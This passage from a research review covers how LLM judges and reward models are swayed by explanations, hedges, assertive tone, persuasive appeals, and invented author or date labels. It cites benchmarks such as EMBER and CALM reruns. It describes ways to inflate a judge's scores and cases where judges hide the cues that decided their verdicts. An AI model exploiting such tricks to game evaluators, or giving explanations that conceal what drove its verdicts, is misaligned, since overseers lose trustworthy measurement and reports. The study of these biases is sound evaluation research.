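The results suggest that judges don't simply reward fluent text. Cai and colleagues measured how predictable each text was to GPT-2, an early language model. By this rough measure of fluency, the vacuous explanation was the most fluent, yet it made judges slightly stricter. It isn't a perfect control, because people found it harder to read than the other explanations and it ends with a claim of only "moderate confidence". But the mismatched explanations, which had no such hedge and were about as predictable as the plausible ones, made all 14 judges much stricter.

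The judges evidently respond to whether an explanation supports the particular answer, but they often fail to check whether the explanation is true. They also made the opposite error, rejecting more than half of the right answers that came with an irrelevant explanation. Their task was only to judge whether the final answer was correct, so they were partly grading the explanation instead.

Stronger support for an answer didn't make judges more likely to accept it, however. Cai and colleagues used another model to estimate how strongly each text implied its answer. Step-by-step reasoning scored lowest of the plausible kinds, at 0.49, against 0.70 for plain explanations, but its effect on acceptance was at least as large. Judges may require an explanation to be relevant enough, but give little extra credit for support beyond that point.

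Even a small addition can make models accept more wrong answers. In the test with photographs, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object named in the answer and labelled it as visual evidence, though the box only showed where the object was, not whether the answer was right. On average, models rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without any explanation, 57.5% with a plain explanation, and 50.3% with the box.

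Experiments with text alone gave similar results. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a workplace chat in which one of four sources disagreed with the others about a number. Sometimes that source described a suitable research method, and sometimes it used technical jargon from the wrong field. A suitable method moved the models' estimates most of the way towards that source's number, while the jargon had almost no effect. In contrast, a 2008 study that Pradhan and Goley cite found that irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more convincing to people.

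The models' answers depended much less on whether the statistics were possible. In some versions, the source with the suitable method reported statistics that its study could not have produced, such as a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from 2,400 customers. Every model identified the problem at least 95% of the time when asked to review that claim alone. In the chat, however, Claude Opus 4.5 moved 67% of the way towards a source with impossible statistics and 68% towards one with valid statistics. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 48% and 58%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one such margin suspicious in its written reasoning but still gave the source significant weight.

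There is some evidence that phrases which merely imitate reasoning can also sway judges. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that they significantly influenced the verdicts of models trained to reason at length. That seems to conflict with JUPE's vacuous control, but JUPE kept its judges' reasoning to a minimum, and models trained on long reasoning may have learned to associate such phrases with good answers. Imitation reasoning is also hard to write without including some support for an answer. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) gives "Most experts agree B is correct" as an example of shallow reasoning. The phrase contains no argument, but it identifies an answer as correct and appeals to expert opinion.

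## Confident tone and hedging

Unlike an explanation, a phrase such as "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure" gives a judge no reasons to check. It only shows how sure the writer is, or wants to seem. This expressed confidence can differ from justified confidence, which is how likely the claim is to be true, given what the writer knows. The two match if about 70% of the claims that a writer calls 70% likely turn out to be true. A single answer can't show whether they match, because a writer who says "probably" and turns out to be right may have been exactly as sure as the evidence allowed.

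### When a hedge should count

A hedge should make no difference when the judge only has to check whether an answer is correct, unless the hedge leaves the answer open. If the question asks for the first prime number after 50, "maybe 51 or 53" doesn't commit to either number. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) uses a grading prompt that marks such an answer incorrect unless every candidate is right, and classifies refusals separately. On single-answer questions, the LLM judge using this prompt agreed with a human annotator 98.0% of the time.

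When the judge has no correct answer to compare with, a hedge is weak evidence of a mistake. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, and unhedged answers 40.2%. The judge therefore has some reason to trust hedged answers less, but if it relied on hedges to find errors, it would miss about three quarters of them.

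A well-placed hedge is a merit if the judge is rating usefulness. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested this with people working alongside an AI system. When hedges appeared on exactly the wrong statements, people's acceptance of those statements fell from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of right ones hardly changed. When the system placed hedges based on its own estimate of its uncertainty, 69% of the hedged statements were wrong. People accepted 49% of the right statements it had hedged by mistake, instead of 87%, though the differences in this condition were not statistically significant.

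*One Bias After Another* proposes an ideal order for a judge that is capable of doing the task. If r is the score, C a right answer, I a wrong one and +U an expression of uncertainty, then

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

A direct right answer is best, and a direct wrong answer is worst because it misleads the reader most. If a judge is scoring only correctness, whether an answer is direct or hedged should not affect its score.

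### The EMBER benchmark

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (preprint 2024, conference paper 2025) introduced the EMBER benchmark, the first systematic test of hedging. EMBER's question-answering part has 2,000 answers to factual questions, written by GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Each answer comes in three versions: plain, with an expression of certainty such as "I am confident", and with an expression of uncertainty such as "I'm not sure". The expressions are the 20 of each kind that language models used most often in an earlier study. The judge model is given a reference answer and decides whether each answer is correct.

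The results are for GPT-4's answers, 844 right and 156 wrong. The acceptance rates are for the plain, certain and uncertain versions, in that order. The last two columns compare d′ and c, calculated from those rates, for the plain and uncertain versions.

| Judge | Right answers accepted (%) | Wrong answers accepted (%) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0 / 90.1 / 47.8 | 53.2 / 38.4 / 12.8 | 1.56 → 1.08 | −0.86 → 0.60 |
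| Llama-3-70B | 94.8 / 94.4 / 91.8 | 32.1 / 26.3 / 23.8 | 2.09 → 2.10 | −0.58 → −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6 / 77.9 / 77.4 | 14.7 / 8.9 / 10.2 | 1.99 → 2.02 | 0.06 → 0.26 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5 / 86.5 / 88.5 | 8.3 / 8.6 / 11.5 | 2.49 → 2.40 | 0.14 → 0.00 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 / 91.2 / 73.7 | 17.9 / 16.7 / 11.4 | 2.37 → 1.84 | −0.27 → 0.29 |

Uncertain wording made Llama-3-8B reject about half of the right answers that it had accepted before, even though it was given the reference answer. Acceptance of right answers fell by 19 points for GPT-4o and by only 3 for Llama-3-70B. Most judges accepted fewer right and wrong answers, which raised c. Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. GPT-4-turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more of both when the wording was uncertain. The effect was smaller on the Bing chatbot's answers, where acceptance of right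 answers fell from 92.4% to 66.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 88.9% to 82.3% for GPT-4o.

Most of these judges favored plain statements, and even expressions of certainty lowered acceptance of right answers. The drop was almost 5 points for both Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, and both also rejected more wrong answers when the answers expressed certainty.

Uncertain wording barely changed how accurately people judged the answers. Nine annotators, three for each version, judged 100 of the answers. They were right 87.3% of the time on the plain and certain versions and 87.0% on the uncertain one. By comparison, on the full set of GPT-4's answers, uncertain wording lowered Llama-3-8B's overall accuracy from about 87% to 54%. The human sample is small, and the annotators agreed with each other less about uncertain answers, but the results easily rule out a drop that large in human accuracy.

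However, some of the judges' strictness may be reasonable. About a fifth of the expressions of uncertainty used are "I don't know", "I cannot provide a definitive answer" or "seems unlikely". "I don't know, but it was Watson and Crick" is an odd sentence, and a judge could read its opening as a refusal. "Seems unlikely" can reverse the claim it accompanies.

EMBER's other part has 823 instructions, each with one right and one wrong response, and no reference answer. The judge chooses between the two responses and sees each pair in both orders. When both responses were plain, GPT-4o chose the right one 93.3% of the time. This fell to 88.3% when the right response sounded uncertain and the wrong one stayed plain. Llama-3-8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, so it chose the wrong response more often than the right one. When the right response sounded uncertain and the wrong one sounded certain, both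 judges chose the right response more often than when the wrong one was plain, GPT-4o 90.3% of the time and Llama-3-8B 52.2%. This again suggests a preference for plain statements over emphatic ones.

These preferences can change which model a judge rates higher. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the experimenters added expressions of uncertainty to GPT-4o's responses, it won only 22.8%. A developer who trained GPT-4o to express uncertainty could therefore see this judge rate it below the weaker model.

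### Confidence as a tie-breaker

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, expected to find the same penalty in other languages. Their benchmark, PolyJudge-Uncertain, has 320 short factual questions, each in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English). Each question has a right and a wrong answer, and each answer has an assertive and a hedged version, which makes 5,120 items. The hedges are mild, such as "I think" and "probably". The only judge is GPT-4o-mini, which always sees a reference answer.

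A pilot with 80 items seemed to confirm the expectation that hedging would make the judge reject more right answers. The judge accepted 95% of assertive right answers and 60% of hedged ones. But Datta and Baitalik examined the errors and found that some of the Hindi sentences were unnatural or ambiguous. They rewrote the templates in simpler language, added quality checks and built the full benchmark. The judge then accepted 99.84% of assertive right answers and 99.92% of hedged ones.

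The repair probably explains much of the change, but it wasn't the only difference. The pilot used five questions, so each of its two acceptance rates came from 20 items, and the gap between them was seven answers. The full benchmark is also so easy for a judge with a reference that a penalty has little room to appear.

Comparing answers in pairs gave a very different result:

| Pair | Assertive answer chosen | Hedged answer chosen | Tie |
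|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1,276 | 0 | 4 |
| Both wrong | 116 | 30 | 1,134 |
| Hedged answer right, assertive answer wrong | 2 | 1,277 | 1 |

The judge was asked which of two answers was more correct and could declare a tie. It usually did so when both answers were wrong, but when both were right, it almost always chose the assertive one. An assertive wrong answer beat a hedged right one only twice in 1,280 comparisons.

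Even this may reflect similarity to the reference answer rather than a preference for confidence. Datta and Baitalik point out that the reference answer is short, so a direct answer looks more like it. A judge choosing the answer closer to the reference would prefer the assertive version when both were right and call a tie when neither matched, which is roughly what this judge did. Running the same pairs without a reference, or with a hedged one, would help separate the two explanations.

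### Why the two benchmarks disagree

The two benchmarks' results are more similar than their terms suggest. The "assertive" answers in PolyJudge-Uncertain are mostly direct statements, so they correspond to EMBER's plain answers, not to those with "I am confident" added. In both benchmarks, judges tend to prefer a plain statement to a hedged one, but the benchmarks differ in how much judges favor a plain answer over a more correct hedged one.

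Wording probably matters most when a judge scores one answer at a time. Both benchmarks give the judge a reference answer in that format, so the reference can't explain why GPT-4o rejected many hedged right answers and GPT-4o-mini almost none. But "I cannot provide a definitive answer" is a much stronger disclaimer than "I think", and the pilot shows that the effect of awkward wording can easily be mistaken for a penalty for doubt. The judges also had more trouble with EMBER's questions, even when the wording was plain.

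Model size explains the gap between the two Llama models, which judged the same answers, but it doesn't explain every difference between models. GPT-4o is stronger than GPT-3.5-turbo, yet uncertain wording lowered its acceptance of right answers by 19 points, compared with 5 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

In pairwise judging, the reference answer is a more plausible explanation for the difference. EMBER's judges had to work out which response was right without one, and hedging misled some of them. GPT-4o-mini could look up the answer in the reference. This fits the prediction from persuasion research that cues lose influence when checking becomes easier, although no experiment here compared the same setup with and without the reference.

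An assertive tone can sway judges more when they compare two answers than when they score each one separately. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested four open Llama and Qwen models in both formats. Another model rewrote the answer that a judge had ranked lower, making it more assertive without changing its content. On average, 35.5% of pairwise verdicts flipped to the rewritten answer, compared with 9.0% of verdicts from separate scores on a scale of 1 to 7.

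The pairwise figure probably overstates the effect of assertiveness. Making the answers wordier flipped 35.2% of verdicts, and making them more polite and agreeable flipped 34.9%, both close to the figure for assertiveness. Three such different styles are unlikely to be equally persuasive. Some of the flips probably came from inconsistent judges or from rewriting of any kind, since a modern model rewrote the answers of much older ones. Including a plain paraphrase as a control would have shown how many flips occurred without a deliberate change in style.

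When two responses followed the instructions equally well, models that scored each one separately gave them the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, but models that compared them directly declared a tie in only 2% to 7%. A judge that avoids ties has to choose between equally good answers based on some other difference, and tone is often the only one. Separate scoring avoids this partly because the scores are coarse, so it may also miss small differences in quality.

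### Newer judges

Newer general-purpose models are less easily misled by a confident tone, though few experiments isolate its effect. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs of answers that people had ranked, made the better one less assertive and the worse one more assertive, and counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The share was 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.0% for Kimi K2, 10.3% for o4-mini and 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 35.3% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Models fine-tuned for judging did worse than most, from 26.3% for JudgeLM-7B to 68.4% for Prometheus-7B.

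Zhou and colleagues credit strong reasoning for the better results, but Kimi K2, which isn't a reasoning model, did about as well. Some of the overturned verdicts would also have changed if the same test had been repeated, and their measure doesn't subtract those changes.

*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) paired confident wrong answers with hedged right ones, using questions from TruthfulQA, a 2022 test built around common misconceptions. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Gemma 4 26B 92.8% and gpt-oss-120b 92.4%. The test had no version without these differences in tone, so the remaining errors may have nothing to do with tone. Still, the result shows that confidence rarely leads Opus 4.6 to a wrong answer on this kind of question. Because one answer was always wrong, we can't tell whether Opus 4.6 would favor the more confident of two equally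 good answers.

Hedges still lower scores on harder material. As described earlier, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave confident versions of research papers lower scores when hedges were added. These judges had no answer key, and a hedge can change what a paper claims, so the lower scores aren't necessarily errors. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* includes newer judges, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, but it tests the effect of emotional tone, not hedging.

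### How training can teach a model to hide doubt

A preference for assertive answers that only breaks ties is more serious in training than on a leaderboard where the better answer still wins. Developers often have a model write several answers to one question and reward those that the judge prefers. If all of the answers are equally correct, the model can learn only from their style. A judge like the one in PolyJudge-Uncertain would then prefer the assertive answers nearly every time, and the model could learn to drop its hedges even if a wrong answer never beat a right one.

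The ideal order of scores shows what an honest model would need instead. Suppose the model has a probability p of being right. Hedging earns more on average than answering directly if

(1 − p) × [r(I+U) − r(I)] > p × [r(C) − r(C+U)]

The left side is the score that hedging gains when the answer is wrong, and the right side is the score it loses when the answer is right. If the two brackets are equal and positive, hedging raises the expected score whenever p is below one half. If the judge scores direct answers higher even when they are wrong, the left side is negative, and hedging doesn't raise the expected score however low p is.

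*One Bias After Another* tested five reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer. All five preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

Numerical statements of confidence have a similar effect. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, attached random confidence scores to identical answers, and reward models consistently preferred high scores whether the answers were good or bad. They also found that after training on human preferences, models answering multiple-choice questions mostly stated confidence near the top of the scale, while the earlier versions had used more of its range. This is consistent with reward models causing overconfidence but doesn't prove it, since the training changed much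 else.

Leng and colleagues therefore tried rewarding confidence only on good answers. One of their methods first scores the answer with its confidence statement removed, giving r̂, and compares this with a running average r̄ of earlier scores. If s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, the final reward is

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5)

Suppose the average score is 1.0. An answer that scores 1.5 gets 1.9 if the model states a confidence of 0.9. An answer that scores 0.5 gets only 0.1 with the same confidence, but 0.9 if the model states 0.1, so the model now gets a higher reward for stating low confidence in a poor answer. This method and a retrained reward model both improved the match between confidence and accuracy, and accuracy stayed about the same or rose. The formula still relies on the reward model's score, so a plausible mistake that scores above average gets a higher reward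 when the model states it confidently.

Training with a reward model that favors confident answers doesn't always make a language model overconfident. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with one of the five reward models that prefer direct wrong answers, and the Llama model's stated confidence didn't change. Its confidence rose only when they also penalized long responses, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell at the same time.

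Developers can also train models to express doubt. The method in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) estimates a model's confidence by sampling its answers repeatedly, converts the estimate into a suitable phrase, and trains the model on the results. A judge with Llama-3-8B's preferences would mark such a model down for expressing doubt.

Rewarding every hedge would create the opposite problem, because a model could then avoid penalties for errors by committing to nothing. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, guards against this by giving each caption an allowance of uncertain phrases that grows with its length. Each phrase beyond the allowance multiplies the reward by about 0.905, so five extra phrases reduce it by nearly 40%. But the penalty depends only on the number of phrases and the caption's length, so it is the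 same whether a model hedges because the photograph is blurred or just to avoid being wrong.

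## Social framing: authority, consensus, flattery and authorship

Social framing, unlike confident wording, refers to other people, such as an expert who supposedly checked the answer or a majority that supposedly agrees with it. Sometimes the appeal is part of the answer, so the answer's author must have written it. In other cases, a label beside the answer describes its author or gives its date, and the label could reasonably be attributed to whoever runs the evaluation. A label is therefore more credible than an appeal, and experiments on the two give quite different results.

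### Appeals inside the answer

In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write deliberately flawed solutions to up to 100 problems from each of six mathematics benchmarks. A judge scored every solution from 0 to 5 for correctness, clarity, completeness and precision, both as written and with a persuasive sentence added. The added sentence doesn't change the mathematics, so it shouldn't raise the score.

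They tested seven kinds of appeal on 14 judges. The table covers the four judges in their main results (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and the 14B and 72B versions of Qwen 2.5), so each appeal has 24 combinations of judge and benchmark. The last column is calculated from their score tables.

| Appeal | What the added sentence claims | Cases where the score rose | Average rise in those cases | Average change in all 24 |
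|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The judge has approved similar solutions before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Authority | A maths expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Reciprocity | The writer took care and hopes for fairness in return | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Approving the solution fits the judge's purpose as a logical model | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Majority | 93% of people agree with the solution | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
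| Flattery | The judge is expert enough to see the solution's merit | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
| Pity | The writer did their best in difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

Hwang and colleagues report averages for only the cases in which the score rose, so even appeals to pity appear to raise scores. Across all 24 cases, appeals to pity and to a claimed majority lowered scores slightly on average.

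These effects are small. A rise of 3.55% takes a score of 3.6 to about 3.73. The largest single rise among these four judges was 8%, when the appeal to consistency raised GPT-3.5-turbo's average on one benchmark from 3.88 to 4.19. The choice of judge matters far more. Without any appeal, GPT-3.5-turbo scored the same flawed solutions about 1.1 points higher than GPT-4o did. Hwang and colleagues don't report how often such a rise changed a ranking or put a solution above a pass mark.

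GPT-4o often gave solutions lower scores when they included an appeal. Claiming that 93% of people agreed lowered the average score it gave on all six benchmarks, by 2.6% to 6.5%, and claiming expert approval lowered it on five. Appeals to pity also lowered it on five, but several of them admit that the solution has imperfections. GPT-4o may have lowered the score because of that admission, as it might for a hedge.

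Hwang and colleagues conclude that all 14 judges are vulnerable and that larger models are no safer. Their other tables only partly support these conclusions. GPT-4o mini's scores fell in most cases. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the largest rise was 10% to 12% for each of the three smallest models, but 3.4% for the 14B model and 5.4% for the 72B one. Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest Llama tested, raised its average score on one benchmark by 53% when a solution claimed expert approval, but this is an outlier, since the rise on the other five was only 3% to 5%.

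Combining appeals had a larger effect than using one alone. For Qwen 2.5 14B, an appeal to consistency raised scores by an average of 2.4% and an appeal to identity by 1.5%, but the two together raised them by 7.8%. This was the most effective of the 21 possible pairs, so a typical pair would have a smaller effect.

Hwang and colleagues also had Qwen 2.5 14B compare two solutions to each of 100 problems. Adding the appeal to consistency to one side raised its share of wins from 36% to 42%. The other side's share barely changed, from 41% to 40.5%, so nearly all of the gain came from ties. As with assertive wording in the previous section, the appeal mainly changed the verdict when the two solutions were close.

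Every solution in the experiment contained mistakes, so we can't tell from the results whether the judges became more lenient overall or worse at telling correct solutions from flawed ones. The experiment also had no neutral sentence as a control, and adding any sentence might change a score slightly.

Claims of authority can also have opposite effects on different models outside grading. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tried to argue six models out of their answers to yes-or-no questions over several turns. On general-knowledge questions, Llama 3.3-70B kept a right answer 45.3% of the time, but only 31.6% when a note gave the persuader a supervisory role. The same kind of note raised Mistral 7B's rate from 8.9% to 27.4%.

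### Labels for author and date

Labels can have much larger effects than appeals. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. After each pair they added invented labels, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author". They then swapped the labels and asked again. The results below show how much the verdicts shifted.

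Dates had the largest effect on GPT-4o. It chose the first factual answer 72% of the time when the labels dated that answer to 2025 and the other to 1950, and 42% when the dates were reversed, a shift of 30 points. For stories, the shift was 16 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash shifted by 16 points for factual answers and 4 for stories.

Both models also favoured human authors over language models, and language models over unknown sources. Most of these shifts were between 3 and 7 points, which is weak evidence from 100 pairs, but they all went in the same direction. The larger shifts were for stories, where the label "human" instead of "language model" made a difference of 16 points with GPT-4o and 22 with Gemini. An expert label, which the researchers tried only with GPT-4o and factual answers, made a difference of 18 points compared with an unknown source, while an ordinary human label made a difference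 of 7.

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The table shows the shifts for stories, in percentage points.

| Judge | 2025 over 1950 | Human over language model | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 7 | 19 |
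| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 45 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 25 | 74 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 25 | 65 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 11 | 46 |

Qwen3-235B's choice between two stories therefore depended mostly on which author was labeled educated. The judges also preferred older authors to younger ones, by up to 29 points for Claude 3 Haiku. GPT-4o's results for dates are the same as in the earlier paper, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence about that model.

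Gender made no consistent difference. The shifts ranged from 6 points towards women to 4 towards men, and no judge showed a clear preference on both kinds of text. A sample of 100 pairs is enough to rule out an effect as large as that of education, but not one of a few points. Ethnicity labels also had small, inconsistent effects. Developers train models to avoid sexist and racist answers, which may be why these labels had little influence, but the experiment can't confirm that.

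The average size of the shift across all labels and judges was about 23 points for stories and 18 for factual answers. This fits the prediction from persuasion research that cues matter more when a judgment is harder to check. But the two sets of texts differ in many other ways, and GPT-4o's response to dates showed the opposite pattern.

An author's nationality can influence models too. Germani and Spitale's *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and a Mistral model rate their agreement with statements on subjects such as the war in Ukraine. All four, including the Chinese model DeepSeek Reasoner, gave the same statements lower ratings when the prompt attributed them to a person from China.

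### When authorship is evidence

A judge sometimes has good reason to consider who wrote a text, as people do when they defer to experts. A judge that can't check a medical claim, for example, should give some weight to the fact that a doctor made it. As with explanations, the weight depends on how much more often a label like "doctor" comes with right answers than with wrong ones.

A label saying that a doctor wrote an answer is evidence that the answer is right if the hospital adds the label from its own staff records and its doctors are right more often than other contributors. But anyone can type "a mathematics expert validated this response", so a judge should ignore that claim. GPT-4o tends to mark solutions down for including it, which would even be reasonable if people with weak answers were more likely to make the claim.

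Even a genuine label should lose its influence once the judge has checked the answer. A mathematician's approval is a reason to expect a proof to be correct, but not a reason to accept a step that the judge has found to be false. The rises in the mathematics experiment, though small, are hard to defend because the judge had everything it needed to check the answers.

How much weight a label deserves also depends on the question. A 2025 answer about tax rates is more likely to be current than one from 1950, so GPT-4o had some reason to prefer recent factual answers. But a story isn't better written because it is new or its author is educated. The shifts of 65 to 74 points for stories are therefore much clearer errors than the 18-point gain GPT-4o gave an expert's factual answer.

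Marioriyad and colleagues treat every effect of a label as a fault, because they think a faithful judge should look only at the text. That standard is right for a writing competition, where organisers often hide entrants' names for the same reason, but too strict for a judge that has to decide which of two claims to believe. The labels in these experiments were invented, but the judge was shown only one version at a time and had no way to detect this. The results therefore measure how much judges rely on labels, not whether accurate labels would make verdicts better or worse.

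### What the explanations leave out

A judge that relies on a label should at least mention it in its explanation. Marioriyad and colleagues asked for a short reason with every verdict, and none of the reasons from GPT-4o or Gemini 2.5 Flash mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

The label made no difference in many pairs, so accurate explanations would not always mention it. But GPT-4o's choices shifted by 30 points with the dates, so at least 30 of the 100 pairs got a different verdict after the swap. In each of those pairs, the dates must have decided at least one of the two verdicts. GPT-4o should therefore have mentioned the dates in at least 30 of its 200 explanations, or 15%, but it mentioned them in none.

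Some judges in *The Judge Who Never Admits* often mentioned the cues in their explanations. For factual answers, Gemma 3 27B mentioned the dates in 46% of its explanations and education in 58%, while Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% and education in 76%. For stories, Qwen3-235B mentioned education in only 13% of its explanations, although its 74-point shift implies that at least 37% should have mentioned it. Labels for human and machine authorship changed most judges' judgments, but no judge mentioned them in more than 2% of its explanations for either kind of text.

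The judges' explanations also mentioned labels that barely affected their verdicts. The author's ethnicity came up in 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations of factual verdicts and in 25% of Gemma 3 27B's. Someone who checked for bias by reading explanations would therefore have suspected these two judges of an ethnic bias that their verdicts don't show, and would have almost completely missed the preference for human authors.

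The prompts may partly explain why judges left the label out of their explanations. The judge was instructed to give a brief reason and to consider correctness and clarity, so citing the label would have shown that it hadn't followed the instructions. This doesn't make the explanations any more useful for finding bias.

Labels can also change a model's explanation without changing its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested five small open models on pairs of summaries with nearly the same content. It labelled one summary as written by an LLM and the other as produced by an older extraction program, then reversed the labels. Even when the verdict was the same as without labels, the models rewrote their explanations heavily, and about 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations leaned towards the label shown. The reported amount of rewriting is doubtful, though. It averages 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where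 1 is the greatest possible difference, which by the paper's own formula would make the explanations nearly opposite in meaning.

The verdicts in that experiment are also hard to interpret. All the movement in verdicts was towards the summary that the label was expected to favour when the labels were correct, but almost none of it was when they were reversed. A simple preference for one kind of author should have produced the same pattern both times. Yet when the researchers corrected the reversed labels and asked again, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Perhaps small models treat any correction as a hint that their first verdict was wrong.

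### Judges of 2026

Most of the judges discussed so far are from 2024 and 2025. In October 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* repeated much of CALM, Ye and colleagues' catalogue of twelve biases in LLM judges, with five newer models and two older ones. The judges chose between two answers, one of which was better according to the dataset. Their prompt told them to ignore the answers' order and length and the assistants' names.

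The table shows how many verdicts per 100 each cue changed, beyond those that changed on a simple repeat. The first two judges are the older ones.

| Cue | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Qwen3.8-27B | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority said to prefer the worse answer | 15 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| Strong model's name on the worse answer, weak one's on the better | 10 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
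| Note on the author's identity | 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Neutral note ("software engineer") | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Invented citation in the worse answer | 13 | 12 | 32 | 14 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Invented citation in the better answer | 7 | 14 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 29 | 26 |
| Emotional tone in either answer | 17 | 30 | 38 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 35 |

Claimed majorities and famous names have little influence on the newer judges. In one test, a added sentence stated that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the better answer in one reply, writing that "popularity is not a measure of accuracy", but it still changed about 6 in 100 verdicts when it saw the sentence.

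Notes about the assistant's identity, such as that it was female, Black or a refugee, had no more effect than the neutral note, which agrees with the null result for gender. This is limited evidence of fairness, because the notes described an AI assistant, and a person's identity usually shows through names, dialect or subject matter rather than a formal note.

CALM's judges favoured answers with citations, but in the rerun only GPT-3.5 Turbo still did. GPT-4o and all five newer judges favoured answers without them. Adding an invented book, web address or quotation to the worse answer raised the newer judges' median accuracy from 67% to 89%, while adding one to the better answer lowered it to 31%. The citation evidently influenced these judges far more than the quality of the answers did.

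That reaction may be partly justified. One answer to a simple question about the life of a bird included an invented 1994 quotation from Nelson Mandela about a bird leaving its nest. A judge that recognises such a citation as invented has found a real fault in the answer. The experiment included no real citations, so it is impossible to tell whether the judges recognised the fakes or would have reacted the same way to any citation.

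Emotional tone was the strongest cue for most judges. GPT-4-Turbo rewrote answers to maths and science questions in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone while keeping the conclusion. The newer judges chose the better answer 97% of the time at the median, but only 30% of the time when it was rewritten in one of these tones. A cheerful tone hurt the answer's chances least. Changing the tone of the worse answer made almost no difference, because the judges rarely chose it anyway.

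Some of this may also be sound judgment. Both answers reached the right result and the worse one was only less clear, so a user might well prefer it to an answer that begins by asking "Do I have to spell it out for you?" Some rewrites of the better answer made nearly every judge prefer the worse one, while others swayed almost none, which suggests that certain rewrites harmed more than the answer's tone. The researchers didn't ask people to compare the same answers, so the judges' choices can't be checked against human preferences.

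Social pressure also works on typed decision models, a newer and cheaper kind of judge that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. Most are LLMs that developers have retrained for this purpose, and a judgment from one costs about a thirty-seventh as much as one from a 2026 LLM judge. A claimed majority clearly biased five of the eight tested. Two of those five are built on Qwen3.8-27B. They changed 26 and 27 verdicts in 100 in response to the claim, while the original model changed 6. The retraining might have caused the difference, but the original model also writes a short explanation before its verdict, which gives it a chance to dismiss the claimed majority. The experiment can't separate these two possible causes.

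## Why judges rely on style, and what changes when someone exploits it

Researchers have offered four main explanations for why style sways LLM judges. Good texts tend to be well presented, so presentation is some evidence of quality. People reward presentation when they rate answers, and models learn from those ratings. Models may also favour text that resembles what they would write, and they may judge a claim by how plausible it sounds when they can't check it. All four could be true of the same judge, but they imply different things about whether stronger judges will be fairer and what happens when writers exploit the preference.

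### Good work and good writing

If better texts are usually better written, a model that learns from many texts and their reception will treat style as a sign of quality. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) found such a link in research papers in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They collected 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online, often before journal publication) and measured writing complexity by sentence length and syllables per word. Among papers with no sign of LLM use, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear later in a journal or at a conference.

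Reviewers' scores for submissions to the ICLR 2024 conference followed the same pattern. The reviewers may have favoured complex prose, so the pattern doesn't prove that the research was better. A model trained on such outcomes would learn to prefer complex prose either way.

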